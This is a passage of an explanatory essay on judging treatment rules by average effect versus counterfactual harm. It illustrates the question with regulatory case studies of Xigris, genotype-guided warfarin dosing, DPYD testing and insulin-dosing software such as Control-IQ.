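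Suppose there are 100 men, 100 women and 100 doses. Whichever sex gets the doses, 49 of the treated patients and 21 of the untreated ones survive, for a total of 70. The average effect is therefore no reason to prefer either sex, but giving the doses to the women avoids killing 21 men with the treatment, and just as many patients survive overall.

If the drug's average effect were larger in men, the same priority would lead to more deaths. The priority also depends on the survey, because with the trial alone the worst-case harm rate is 21% for both sexes, and the method Scauda and colleagues propose would rank them equally. If the doctors asked men which treatment they want, they could give 70 doses to the men who want the drug and the remaining 30 to women chosen at random. About 99 of the 200 patients would then survive, compared with 70 when the doctors allocate doses by sex alone.

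### Which preferences data can settle

A hospital that still wants to give harm extra weight may not be able to use a trial to choose between rules. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider losses, or penalties, that may depend on what would have happened under every option. They show that a trial can be relied on to identify which of two rules has the lower average loss if and only if the loss is additive.

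An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under just one option. It may also include a term that depends on several outcomes together, if that term is the same whatever the doctor decides. Each trial arm shows the average outcome under one option, which is enough to calculate the first kind of term. The second kind cancels out when we compare rules.

A loss that treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one is not additive, because the penalty depends jointly on the patient's outcomes with and without treatment. If a treated patient dies, the treatment counts as causing the death only if the patient would have survived untreated. Since no one can observe both outcomes for the same patient, a hospital with this preference has to assume how the two are related or plan for the worst case.

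Koch and Imai prove that, with only two treatment options, every additive loss ranks all rules in the same way as some ordinary loss. So if a hospital is choosing between a drug and no drug, and its preference about harm changes its decisions, a trial cannot always show which rule best fits that preference.

With three or more options, a treatment rule can take account of regret over choosing a harsher option than necessary. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and who regrets a harsh decision if a more lenient one would also have prevented a crime. A doctor might similarly regret operating on a patient who would have recovered with physiotherapy. A trial that includes physiotherapy shows how many similar patients recover with it, and so how large the average regret would be. This kind of regret covers unnecessary treatment, but not the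 deaths that a treatment causes.

### Two AI systems with the same average

Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic do well under current care, and that 840 would do well under either of two AI systems. System A would change the treatment of 50 of the 1,000 patients, and system B would change the treatment of 300. A produces a net gain of 40 good outcomes from 50 changes, so it can harm at most 5 patients. B could help 170 and harm 130, or it could help 40, harm nobody and make no difference to the other 260.

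Judging only by average survival or recovery, Dawid and Senn would have no reason to prefer either system. They would advise looking for groups of patients in which one system does better, and recording what the clinicians had planned to do. For example, if B does worse than the clinicians when they plan surgery, the clinic could use B for everyone else and get a better average than either system offers now.

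Mueller and Pearl would also want to know what happens when clinicians decide for themselves, but they would use this information to narrow the range of possible harm from each system. If the range for B remained wide, a clinic that gives harm extra weight would choose A. That choice would not reduce the average benefit, so critics of harm limits would have little reason to object. The clinic should compare both systems with its current care, rather than with each other in turn, to avoid the kind of circle Sawant and Stensrud describe.

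The two sides would disagree if B were slightly better. Suppose 845 of every 1,000 patients would do well with B and 840 with A, and nobody could find a group in which B did worse than current care. Dawid and Senn would choose B. A clinic that gives harm extra weight might still choose A and give up the five additional good outcomes, because B could harm as many as 127 patients, though it may harm none.

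## How have regulators and trials judged rules for choosing who gets a drug?

When a regulator limits a drug to patients above a certain severity score, or ties the dose to a gene variant, the label acts as a treatment rule. Later trials have tested several of these rules, including those for a sepsis drug, a blood thinner and a family of cancer drugs.

### Xigris: treating only the sickest

Xigris is an artificial version of activated protein C, a substance the body uses to limit clotting. Its manufacturer, Eli Lilly, tested it in PROWESS, the sepsis trial that Wu and colleagues use as an example of hidden harm. *Efficacy and safety of recombinant human activated protein C for severe sepsis* (2001) reported that 24.7% of patients on Xigris died within 28 days, compared with 30.8% on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early because a planned interim analysis showed a significant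 difference.

But the benefit was uneven. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the problem for its outside advisers in *Questions for AIDAC*, which divides the patients into four groups by APACHE II score. This score runs from 0 to 71 and combines age, chronic illnesses and current test results. A higher score means a higher risk of death.

| APACHE II score | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on Xigris | Change in percentage points |
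|---|---|---|---|
| 3–19 | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| 20–24 | 26% | 22% | −3 |
| 25–29 | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| 30–53 | 49% | 38% | −11 |

If these rates were exact, Xigris would have killed at least 3% of the patients in the lowest group, since the harm rate cannot be smaller than the fall in survival. But the confidence interval for the relative risk in that group ran from 0.78 to 2.02, so the drug might instead have lowered the death rate there.

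The investigators also attributed four deaths among the 850 patients on Xigris (about 0.5%) to bleeding caused by the drug, and none in the placebo group. These deaths are adverse events, and the 0.5% is not a harm rate.

Besides a rule based on severity, the FDA asked its advisers whether to limit Xigris to patients with laboratory signs of abnormal clotting, and whether heparin, another anticoagulant, weakened its effect. Xigris lowered the death rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in patients who were not on low-dose heparin and by 3 or 4 points in those who were, depending on when the investigators recorded heparin use. Huggett (2001) reported that the advisers split 10 to 10 on the drug's safety and efficacy.

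The FDA approved Xigris in November 2001, but only for adults with severe sepsis and "a high risk of death (e.g., as determined by APACHE II)". FDA's *Product Approval Information* (2001) also lists the further trials that Lilly agreed to run. The largest would enroll about 11,350 lower-risk adults, with APACHE II scores of 24 or less, and another would enroll about 500 children. A third would test heparin in about 2,000 high-risk adults, all of whom would get Xigris. None would compare Xigris with placebo in the high-risk adults for whom the FDA had just approved it.

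This rule was the kind that requires a minimum effect in each group. Among patients with scores of 25 or more, 31% died on Xigris and 44% on placebo. Among those with lower scores, 19% died in both arms. The label, *Xigris* (2004), also reports deaths after a year. The benefit had lasted among the high-scoring patients, of whom 48% had died on Xigris and 59% on placebo. Among the low-scoring patients, 35% had died on Xigris and 28% on placebo, though chance could explain that difference.

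The evidence for treating the two halves differently was weaker than it appears from these figures. The relative risk of death was 0.71 in the sicker half and 0.99 in the less sick half. Judging by the confidence intervals, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the drug reduced risk by the same proportion in everyone. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison chosen in advance. But researchers looked at many subgroups in PROWESS, and *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) in severe sepsis*, a systematic review, points out that this made a false positive more likely.

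### A different rule in Europe

European regulators used the same trial to write a different rule. They approved Xigris in 2002 for patients with at least two failing organs, partly because APACHE II scores are difficult to determine. A patient with one failing organ and a score of 28 could therefore get the drug in the US but not in Europe. A patient with two failing organs and a score of 20 could get it in Europe but not in the US, at least if US doctors followed the score.

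Lilly's ADDRESS trial in lower-risk adults partly tested both rules. It was meant to show a benefit in patients outside the American rule. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) for adults with severe sepsis and a low risk* (2005) reports that 18.5% of patients died on Xigris and 17.0% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Serious bleeding was more common on Xigris (3.9% compared with 2.2%). Lilly stopped enrolment after 2,640 patients because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit.

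So the FDA seemed to have been right to exclude these patients. But ADDRESS also admitted anyone with a single failing organ, whatever their score, so it included 324 patients with scores of 25 or more. Wiedermann and Kaneider (2005), in *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy*, compared them with the high-scoring patients in PROWESS:

| Patients with scores of 25 or more | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on Xigris |
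|---|---|---|
| PROWESS (817 patients) | 43.7% | 30.9% |
| ADDRESS (324 patients) | 24.5% | 29.7% |

The increase in ADDRESS could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two trials. Part of the explanation may be that the ADDRESS patients were less ill than their scores implied, since far fewer of them died on placebo. In that case, the score was a poor way to identify patients who would benefit. Another possibility is that the benefit in PROWESS was not real. Wiedermann and Kaneider concluded that only another trial could settle the matter.

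The European rule did little better. In PROWESS, 26.5% of patients with two or more failing organs died on Xigris and 33.9% on placebo. In ADDRESS, the figures were 20.7% and 21.9%. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Discussion* (2005), Lilly argued that the results were compatible because the confidence interval from ADDRESS included the PROWESS estimate. The company also pointed out that patients whom a hospital enrolled later in the trial did better on the drug than its first few, and attributed this to doctors learning how to use it. The agency's outside experts thought the pattern might mean that the drug had little effect in lower-risk patients, and were split on whether its benefits outweighed its risks in everyone with multiple organ failure.

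The committee voted 24 to 2 to keep the approval. It added that doctors should use Xigris mainly when they could start it within 24 hours of organ failure, partly on the theory that patients whose organs fail in quick succession are the sickest and respond best. The two dissenters wanted to suspend the drug because ADDRESS had shown no difference from placebo, overall or in the group for which Europe had approved it.

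ADDRESS also identified a group that Xigris may have harmed on average. Among patients with a single failing organ and recent surgery, 67 of 323 (21%) died on Xigris, compared with 44 of 313 (14%) on placebo. The European rule already excluded these patients, but the FDA's rule included them if their scores were high enough. The US label gained a warning to weigh the risks carefully.

### The trial that ended it

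In 2007 the European agency concluded that no later study had reproduced the PROWESS result and asked Lilly for a new placebo-controlled trial. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports that trial, which enrolled 1,697 patients whose blood pressure had stayed so low that they needed drugs to raise it. After 28 days, 26.4% of patients on Xigris and 24.2% on placebo had died. After 90 days, 34.1% and 32.7% had died. The drug's effect did not differ significantly between patients with APACHE II scores above and below 25, or between any other groups chosen in advance.

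Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide in October 2011. Wu and colleagues write that growing evidence of adverse effects led to the withdrawal, but in the notice they cite, the FDA (2011) attributes it to "failure to show a survival benefit". The European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy* reports severe bleeding in 1.2% of patients on the drug and 1.0% on placebo. Australia's regulator, the TGA, said the withdrawal was "not based on safety concerns".

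Doctors had reasons to worry about bleeding. The Medical Letter's *Xigris Withdrawn* notes that studies after approval found higher bleeding rates than PROWESS had. *Xigris (Drotrecogin alfa (activated))* (2009), an FDA notice, describes a review of 73 patients' records in which serious bleeding occurred in 7 of the 20 patients who had a known risk factor for it and in 2 of the other 53. The drug stayed on the market despite these findings and was withdrawn when it no longer showed an average benefit.

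This makes Xigris a weaker argument for harm limits than Wu and colleagues suggest. A harm-limited rule would have relied on the same PROWESS estimates. With a 5% limit, the pessimistic version would have given Xigris to nearly all patients with scores of 25 to 29 and to nobody else, because that group had the largest gain relative to its worst-case harm. Fewer patients would have received a useless drug, but the rule would still have been wrong about who benefits.

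Sinha, Kerchberger and colleagues later found a candidate for a better rule. In *Identifying molecular phenotypes in sepsis*, they used clinical data and blood markers to sort the patients in Ranieri's trial into two types. About two-thirds had the less inflamed type, and the response to Xigris differed between the types (p = 0.0043). Among patients with the less inflamed type, 24.3% died on the drug and 19.5% on placebo, according to the review *Vascular leak in sepsis*. If both types were evenly divided between the arms, the death rates in the more inflamed type must have been about 31% on the drug and 34% on placebo. Like the APACHE II result, this difference came from re-examining a finished trial, so only a new trial could show whether it is real.

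### Warfarin: dosing by genotype

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies several-fold between patients. Doctors adjust it using a blood test called the INR, which for most patients should be between 2 and 3. A lower value raises the risk of clots, and a higher value raises the risk of bleeding. Variants of two genes explain much of the variation in dose: CYP2C9, which affects how fast the body breaks warfarin down, and VKORC1, which affects how sensitive the body is to it.

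In 2007 the FDA added information about these genes to the label, and in 2010 it added a table of expected doses for each combination of variants. It did not require doctors to test patients for the variants. The case for the table was that genes predict the dose a patient will eventually need, but no large trial had yet shown that patients do better when doctors use this information from the start.

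Three trials then tested the idea. *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel and colleagues, 2013) reports on COAG, a US trial. *A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Warfarin* (Pirmohamed and colleagues, 2013) reports on EU-PACT, a trial in the UK and Sweden. *Effect of Genotype-Guided Warfarin Dosing on Clinical Events and Anticoagulation Control Among Patients Undergoing Hip or Knee Arthroplasty* (Gage and colleagues, 2017) reports on GIFT, a US trial in people aged 65 or over who were having a hip or knee replaced.

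| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main outcome | With genotype | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAG | 1,015 | Algorithm using clinical information only | Time in the target INR range, first 4 weeks | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| EU-PACT | 455 | Standard starting doses | Time in the target INR range, first 12 weeks | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| GIFT | 1,650 | Algorithm using clinical information only | Major bleeding, INR of 4 or more, blood clot or death | 10.8% | 14.7% |

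COAG and EU-PACT, published together, used different baselines, which may explain why their results seemed to conflict. In EU-PACT, the comparison group's starting doses depended on little more than age. The genotype group's doses also took account of body size and other medicines, so some of the improvement may have come from that clinical information rather than the genes. COAG used the clinical information to set doses in both groups, and adding genetic information brought no improvement on average.

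GIFT made the same comparison as COAG but found a benefit. Most of the difference, however, came from INR readings of 4 or more, which are a warning sign rather than an injury. In the genotype group, 56 patients had such a reading, compared with 77 in the other group. Major bleeding, which matters more to patients, affected only 2 and 8 people respectively.

### Why the warfarin rule did worse in Black patients

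In COAG, genotype-guided dosing had different effects in Black patients and other patients, which the trial's average obscured. Black patients, who made up about a quarter of the trial, spent 35.2% of the time in the target range with genotype-guided doses and 43.5% with clinical ones, a loss of about two days over the four weeks. The other patients did slightly better with genotype-guided doses, though not by a statistically significant amount. The difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant.

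The most likely cause is that COAG's algorithm left out some variants that slow the breakdown of warfarin. It included the two CYP2C9 variants that are most common in people of European descent, but not others, such as CYP2C9\*8, that are found mostly in people of African descent. It therefore calculated doses for patients with one of these other variants as if they had no variants.

Suppose that patients with no variants need 6 mg a day and patients with an untested variant need 4.5 mg. An algorithm developed where almost nobody has the untested variant learns to give 6 mg to patients with a clear test result, which is correct for nearly everyone there. If a fifth of patients in another population have the variant, the same rule gives those patients a third more than they need. The average effect for patients with the same recorded characteristics, x, differs between the two populations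 because x describes a different mix of people in each.

A rule that doesn't use genetic information can avoid this mistake, because it doesn't raise the dose when a genetic test comes back clear. Extra information can therefore make a rule worse for some patients. EU-PACT could not have detected the problem because nearly all its patients were white, as were about nine in ten of GIFT's.

COAG's finding is evidence of interventionist harm to Black patients as a group. The investigators could detect this harm because they had enrolled enough Black patients and analysed their results separately.

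### Gene tests before chemotherapy

An enzyme called DPD breaks down the cancer drugs fluorouracil and capecitabine, which are both fluoropyrimidines. On a normal dose, patients with little DPD can suffer severe diarrhoea, infections and bone marrow damage, and those with none can die. Variants of the gene DPYD cause much of this deficiency. Roughly 3% to 8% of people of European descent have a partial deficiency, while complete deficiency is rare.

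Under the usual rule, patients with a complete deficiency get another treatment, and those with a partial deficiency start on a lower dose, often half. The rule is meant to prevent adverse events, not to improve the drug's effect on the cancer.

The main evidence came from Dutch studies without a randomized comparison. Deenen and colleagues (2016), in *Upfront Genotyping of DPYD\*2A to Individualize Fluoropyrimidine Therapy*, gave reduced doses to 18 patients with one high-risk variant. Severe side effects occurred in 28% of them, compared with 73% of earlier patients who had the same variant and got full doses. Henricks and colleagues (2018), in *DPYD genotype-guided dose individualisation of fluoropyrimidine therapy in patients with cancer*, tested about 1,100 patients for four variants and found that 85 had one. Even on reduced doses, 39% of these patients had severe side effects, compared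 with 23% of the others. Reduced doses seemed to help patients with the rarer, more dangerous variants most, and to make little difference for those with the most common one.

In 2020 the European Medicines Agency recommended testing every patient before treatment, either for DPYD variants or for uracil, which builds up in the blood when a patient lacks the enzyme DPD. It accepted comparisons with past patients as evidence, presumably because the mechanism is well understood and the harm can be fatal. A randomized trial would also have required doctors to give full doses to patients they already knew were at high risk.

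The FDA took longer. For years it warned of the danger on its labels but did not recommend a test, and it said there was too little evidence to recommend a specific dose for patients with a partial deficiency. It changed the capecitabine label in 2022 and the fluorouracil label in 2024 to suggest that doctors consider testing. Since 2025, the labels have called for a DPYD test before treatment unless the patient needs to start immediately. The FDA moved close to the European position without a new randomized trial of the rule.

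A lower dose may also be less effective against the cancer, which is the reason for caution. A patient whose tumour grows because the dose was needlessly low has suffered counterfactual harm. Knikman and colleagues (2023), in *Survival of Patients With Cancer With DPYD Variant Alleles and Dose-Individualized Fluoropyrimidine Therapy*, matched patients on reduced doses with similar patients who had no variant. Overall survival was about the same, but the cancer progressed sooner in patients with the most common variant. The lower dose had also done least to prevent side effects in that group.

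Like the warfarin algorithm, the test is less reliable for patients of African descent. The four variants in the Dutch study are found mainly in Europeans, so a patient of African descent who tests negative may still have a different variant that reduces DPD activity.

### PREPARE and the patients whose treatment did not change

The PREPARE trial tested a much broader rule. Swen and colleagues (2023), in *A 12-gene pharmacogenetic panel to prevent adverse drug reactions*, studied 6,944 patients in seven European countries who were starting one of several dozen drugs, including warfarin and the fluoropyrimidines. Doctors and pharmacists of tested patients got advice on the drug or dose if the patient's genes warranted a change, while the other patients got usual care. The researchers randomized countries, not patients, to begin with either testing or usual care, and each country switched after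 19 months.

Among patients whose genes warranted a change in treatment, 21.0% had a significant adverse reaction with testing, compared with 27.7% without it. Swen and colleagues concluded that a gene panel could reduce the odds of an adverse reaction by about 30%.

Critics pointed to the patients whose genes did not call for any change. The control patients also had their genes tested, after their follow-up had ended, so the same comparison is possible for both kinds of patient:

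| Patients | Reactions with usual care | Reactions with testing | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes called for a change | 27.7% | 21.0% | 6.8 |
| Genes did not call for a change | 28.8% | 21.7% | 7.2 |

Adverse reactions fell just as much in patients whose prescriptions the rule did not change, and the genetic advice is very unlikely to have caused that. Everyone knew who had been tested, and deciding whether a symptom is a reaction to a drug is partly subjective. Patients who believed that their medicine suited their genes may have reported fewer problems, and staff may have attributed fewer of them to the drug. The trial randomized only seven countries, so other differences between the two periods may also have contributed.

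If the same influences affected both groups equally, the genetic advice had no measurable effect. It may still have prevented some serious reactions, since the panel covered many drugs and few patients needed a change for most of them, but the trial's headline result is not good evidence that it did. The comparison in the table works for any rule that leaves most patients' treatment unchanged, because an improvement among those patients must come from something other than the rule's choices.

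### What the regulators weighed

In all three cases, regulators relied on average outcomes and rates of adverse events, either for all patients or for large groups. For Xigris, they had data on deaths from a randomized trial. For warfarin, the FDA had evidence about doses, and for the fluoropyrimidines, both agencies had comparisons with earlier patients.

Regulators' general guidance fits this approach. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) organizes a decision around the condition, the current treatment options, the benefits, and the risks and ways to manage them. The European Medicines Agency summarizes its decisions in an effects table, which lists the main benefits and side effects with the results for each arm of the trial. Those results give only a range for the harm rate.

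Regulators sometimes look at several outcomes in the same patient. In the 2005 review of Xigris, Lilly's analysis included a combined measure of death or serious bleeding. A trial can measure this directly, unlike the harm rate, because it can observe both outcomes in a patient on the same treatment.

The regulators did not cite a counterfactual harm rate in explaining these decisions, and one would have helped little with Xigris. In PROWESS, the trial that led to the drug's approval, the worst-case harm rate was 24.7%, the share of patients who died on the drug. In the trial that led to its withdrawal, the rate was 26.4%. Almost any limit on the worst-case rate would have allowed the drug both times or rejected it both times. The average effect changed from six fewer deaths per hundred patients in the first trial to about two more in the second.

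## What does software that doses insulin show about approval?

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to take it every day, in doses that vary with food, exercise, sleep and illness. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness and death within hours. Too little usually damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, but if the supply stops completely, a patient can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in less than a day. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, so it can reveal when a dose was too high or too low.

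Regulators have probably dealt with insulin software for longer than any other software that chooses or delivers a treatment. Some products, called closed-loop controllers, set the dose and make a pump deliver it. Others recommend pump settings for a clinician to approve. The FDA accepted much thinner evidence for the first product that only recommends settings than for Control-IQ, a controller it authorized the following year.

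### How a closed-loop controller works

Control-IQ is insulin pump software from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* reproduces the FDA's decision memo, which explains how the software works. It predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead from recent sensor readings, the insulin already delivered, and what the patient has entered about food, exercise and sleep. Every five minutes it can raise, lower or stop the steady background flow of insulin, called basal insulin, to try to keep glucose between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. If predicted glucose is too high, the software can also give an extra dose. Patients still have to request their own insulin for meals.

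Control-IQ is a treatment rule that can change the dose 288 times a day, or more than 52,000 times in six months. No clinician could check every dose, so the caution has to be built into the software. The target range starts well above 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, and patients cannot lower it. An exercise mode raises the range to 140–160 mg/dL. The software also limits the basal rate, and it stops basal insulin when it predicts low blood sugar, because a pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered.

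A controller also needs a fallback for when its sensor fails. Omnipod 5, a rival system, delivers no more than a preprogrammed basal rate after 20 minutes without readings, according to Innolitics. The patient then gets something close to ordinary pump treatment.

### The trial behind Control-IQ

The main trial enrolled 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, at seven US centres. For six months, two-thirds of them used Control-IQ and the rest used a pump and sensor without automation.

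| Outcome | Control-IQ (112 people) | No automation (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| Severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |
| Other reported episodes of high blood sugar or ketosis | 13 | 2 |

After adjustment for differences at the start, Control-IQ increased time in the target range by about 2.6 hours a day and reduced time below 70 by 13 minutes a day. Giving everyone more insulin would have reduced high readings but caused more lows, so the improvement in both is good evidence that the software timed its doses better. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials and found a similar gain in time in range, about 12 percentage points, but no clear change in daytime lows.

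The FDA thought that Control-IQ users might have been more likely to report episodes of high blood sugar or ketosis, which could explain why their 13 episodes look worrying even allowing for the larger group. Home ketone readings support this explanation. There were 14 high readings among the 112 Control-IQ users and 15 among the other 56 people.

The software also malfunctioned twice, and the investigators paused the study each time. The first fault wrongly stopped basal insulin and then gave some people too much insulin, though nobody was injured. The second wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 people, one of whom developed ketosis. Patches corrected both faults, so the trial's averages cover more than one version of the rule.

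The trial was too small to measure rare emergencies. None of the 112 participants had a severe low in six months, but the true rate could still have been about 5 per 100 users a year. The participants were also unusually well educated. The FDA therefore ordered a year-long follow-up study of at least 1,354 users to compare their rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis with those under standard care. In 2020 the FDA extended the approval to children aged 6 to 13 and required the follow-up to include them too, according to Innolitics.

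*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* later reported lower rates of both emergencies over 12 months than in historical data. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because people who choose a new pump may differ from earlier patients, and other parts of diabetes care have also improved.

### Advice that a clinician has to approve

The DreaMed Advisor Pro analyses a patient's glucose, insulin and meal records and recommends changes to three pump settings: the basal rate, the amount of insulin for a given amount of carbohydrate, and the correction factor, which determines how much insulin the patient takes for a high reading. A clinician can approve, change or reject each recommendation.

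The FDA authorized the software in June 2018 based on two small studies, described in Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*. In one, nine specialists reviewed the records of 15 young patients. The software's advice was broadly similar to theirs on the first two settings but differed on the correction factor. The specialists also disagreed with each other, so whether the software's advice differed from the specialist's depended on which of them was treating the patient.

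The other study compared six children whose settings followed the software's advice with seven whose settings followed a physician's. The software group spent more time in the target glucose range and less time below it. The FDA said the two studies could not demonstrate greater effectiveness. It authorized the software anyway, mainly because it might save time and allow more frequent adjustments, and because clinicians could reject unsafe advice. The FDA also listed over-reliance on the software as a risk, and clinicians who rely on it too much are less likely to catch unsafe advice.

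Two years later, *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reported a trial that randomly assigned 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21 to dose adjustments guided by either the software or physicians at specialist centres. Both groups had their doses reviewed every three weeks for six months.

| Outcome | Software | Specialist physicians |
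|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Readings below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Severe low blood sugar | 0 | 2 |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 1 |

The software met the trial's test of being no worse than the physicians on both glucose measures. Judging by the spread of the results, it could have been anywhere from about 6 percentage points worse than them to 3 points better on time in range. The difference in severe events could easily be due to chance. The comparison was demanding because few patients have a specialist adjusting their doses every three weeks, but both groups still spent about half their time outside the target range. A charity funded the trial through DreaMed, the company that makes the software, according to the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020).

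The review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* identified only two multicentre randomized trials of insulin decision support, including this one. The other, in people who inject insulin, found no significant improvement.

### What the FDA required

By default, US law puts a new type of device in class III, the highest-risk class, which requires full premarket approval. Tandem's earlier Basal-IQ, which could suspend insulin but not add any, went through that process, as FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* shows. Tandem took Control-IQ through the De Novo process instead, which Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) describes as a pathway for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. The FDA put Control-IQ in class II because it thought a set of "special controls" could manage the danger of insulin dosing.

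FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out those controls. Among other things, a manufacturer must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and cover every use on the label
- follow-up after approval to look for rare adverse events, if the FDA considers it necessary
- evidence that patients can operate the device safely
- safe treatment when the sensor, software and pump lose contact
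- a record of dose commands, malfunctions and alarms
- a label that describes the device's safety, including rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis

Nothing on the list sets a maximum rate of low blood sugar. The FDA requires manufacturers to measure and publish the rate, then judges whether the benefits justify it. The Control-IQ memo notes that time in range, the trial's main measure of success, is "not a validated surrogate marker" for clinical outcomes, so the FDA also considered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months.

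Software that only gives advice faces lighter requirements. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) calls for a strategy to minimize dosing errors and "robust data" on clinical validity, and it bars such software from automated dosing. It does not specifically require follow-up for rare events or a label that gives rates of severe low blood sugar.

Once the FDA has created a device class, later products can use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route is less burdensome than a new De Novo request, but the special controls still apply. Insulet used it for the Omnipod 5 controller, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

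### New trials for new patients

The requirement to cover every use on the label has led to new trials as companies extend their software to more patients. One trial supported Control-IQ's 2025 clearance for type 2 diabetes (Innolitics), and another, CIRCUIT, supported its 2026 clearance for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (Innolitics, *Control-IQ+ technology*).

Researchers have also tested other software that recommends insulin doses. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying and colleagues compared an AI system with senior endocrinologists treating hospital patients. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (2025) reports on an app that gives weekly dose advice to people who inject insulin.

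| Patients | Comparison | Result with software, without it | Severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 319 adults with type 2 diabetes | Sensor without automated dosing | 64%, 52% of time in range | One severe low, cause unclear |
| 91 pregnant women with type 1 diabetes | Usual insulin treatment and a sensor | 67%, 52% of time in a narrower range | Severe lows: 0, 1; ketoacidosis: 2, 1 |
| 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes | Senior endocrinologists | 76%, 74% of time in range | No increase in adverse events |
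| 84 adults with type 1 diabetes on injections | Non-adaptive dose calculator | HbA1c fell by 0.5, 0.1 points | None |

The two Control-IQ trials found large gains, but they compared the software with treatment that had no automated dosing. Ying and colleagues used a tougher comparison and found a difference that could be due to chance. Their trial lasted only five days, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Tandem, which makes Control-IQ, ran the type 2 diabetes trial, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025).

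CIRCUIT shows why the same software may need new evidence for a new group. Control-IQ has no pregnancy mode, although glucose targets are lower in pregnancy. Women using it therefore kept it in sleep mode, which aims for 112.5–120 mg/dL, for 84% of the time before delivery, and their clinicians made the pump settings more aggressive as pregnancy progressed. Women in both groups averaged 19 contacts with their clinic, so the trial tested Control-IQ together with close specialist care. Women without such care may benefit less. The trial found no significant differences in the babies' health, but it was too small to rule out real ones.

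### When the pump stops

In November 2026 the FDA gave its most serious classification to a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, which also run Control-IQ. Newsroom America (2026) reports that the pumps can falsely detect a blockage and stop insulin until the user responds to the alarm. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall* (2026) reports that Tandem had recalled a phone app for its t:slim pump a month before the Mobi recall. The FDA put the app recall in a less serious class.

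The Mobi fault is in blockage detection, not dose calculation. Control-IQ's main trial could not have revealed it, because everyone in the Control-IQ group used a different pump, the t:slim X2. The FDA lets a controller work with any pump that meets its specifications, so patients can use combinations that the original trial never tested.

The fault also shows that stopping insulin is not always safe. A short suspension can prevent dangerously low blood sugar, but the suspension itself becomes dangerous if the user sleeps through the alarm. Returning to preset dosing, as Omnipod 5 does when sensor data are missing, avoids that problem, but it would not help if the pump falsely signaled that no insulin could get through.

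The injury count does not give a harm rate, but the FDA did not need one to act, because it was clear how the fault could injure people.

### Which other systems are like this?

Insulin software was easier to approve because a sensor quickly shows the effects of a bad dose, the software adjusts a single drug, and patients can return to a familiar treatment if it fails. Most other clinical AI has only some of these advantages:

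| Use | How quickly does harm show? | What can the software do? | What is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing in hospital | Within hours, through glucose tests | Change one drug's dose | The clinician's own dosing |
| Warfarin dosing | Blood tests change within days, but bleeds and clots are rare | Change one drug's dose | Standard dosing |
| Choosing an antidepressant | Often over weeks, and partly through patients' own reports | Suggest one drug from a list | The clinician's own choice |
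| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Missed disease may take years to cause vision loss | Refer or retest later | An examination by a specialist |
| General medical advice from a chatbot | Often nobody records the outcome | Suggest almost anything | None, if the patient acts alone |

Severe events are also rare with insulin software, which makes counterfactual harm easier to limit. One person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis, so the software could have caused it in at most 1 of those 112 people, or 0.9%. The worst-case harm rate for Xigris in PROWESS was 24.7%. When a bad outcome is rare on the new treatment, a cap on adverse events has almost the same effect as a limit on counterfactual harm, and it requires no assumption about how each patient's outcomes with and without the treatment are related.

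This does not work for time in range, because some people's control may have got worse despite the average gain of 11 percentage points. But unlike sepsis, diabetes is lifelong, so patients can compare their readings before and after they start using a controller, and switch it off if they do worse.

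## What do trials show about AI that recommends treatment?

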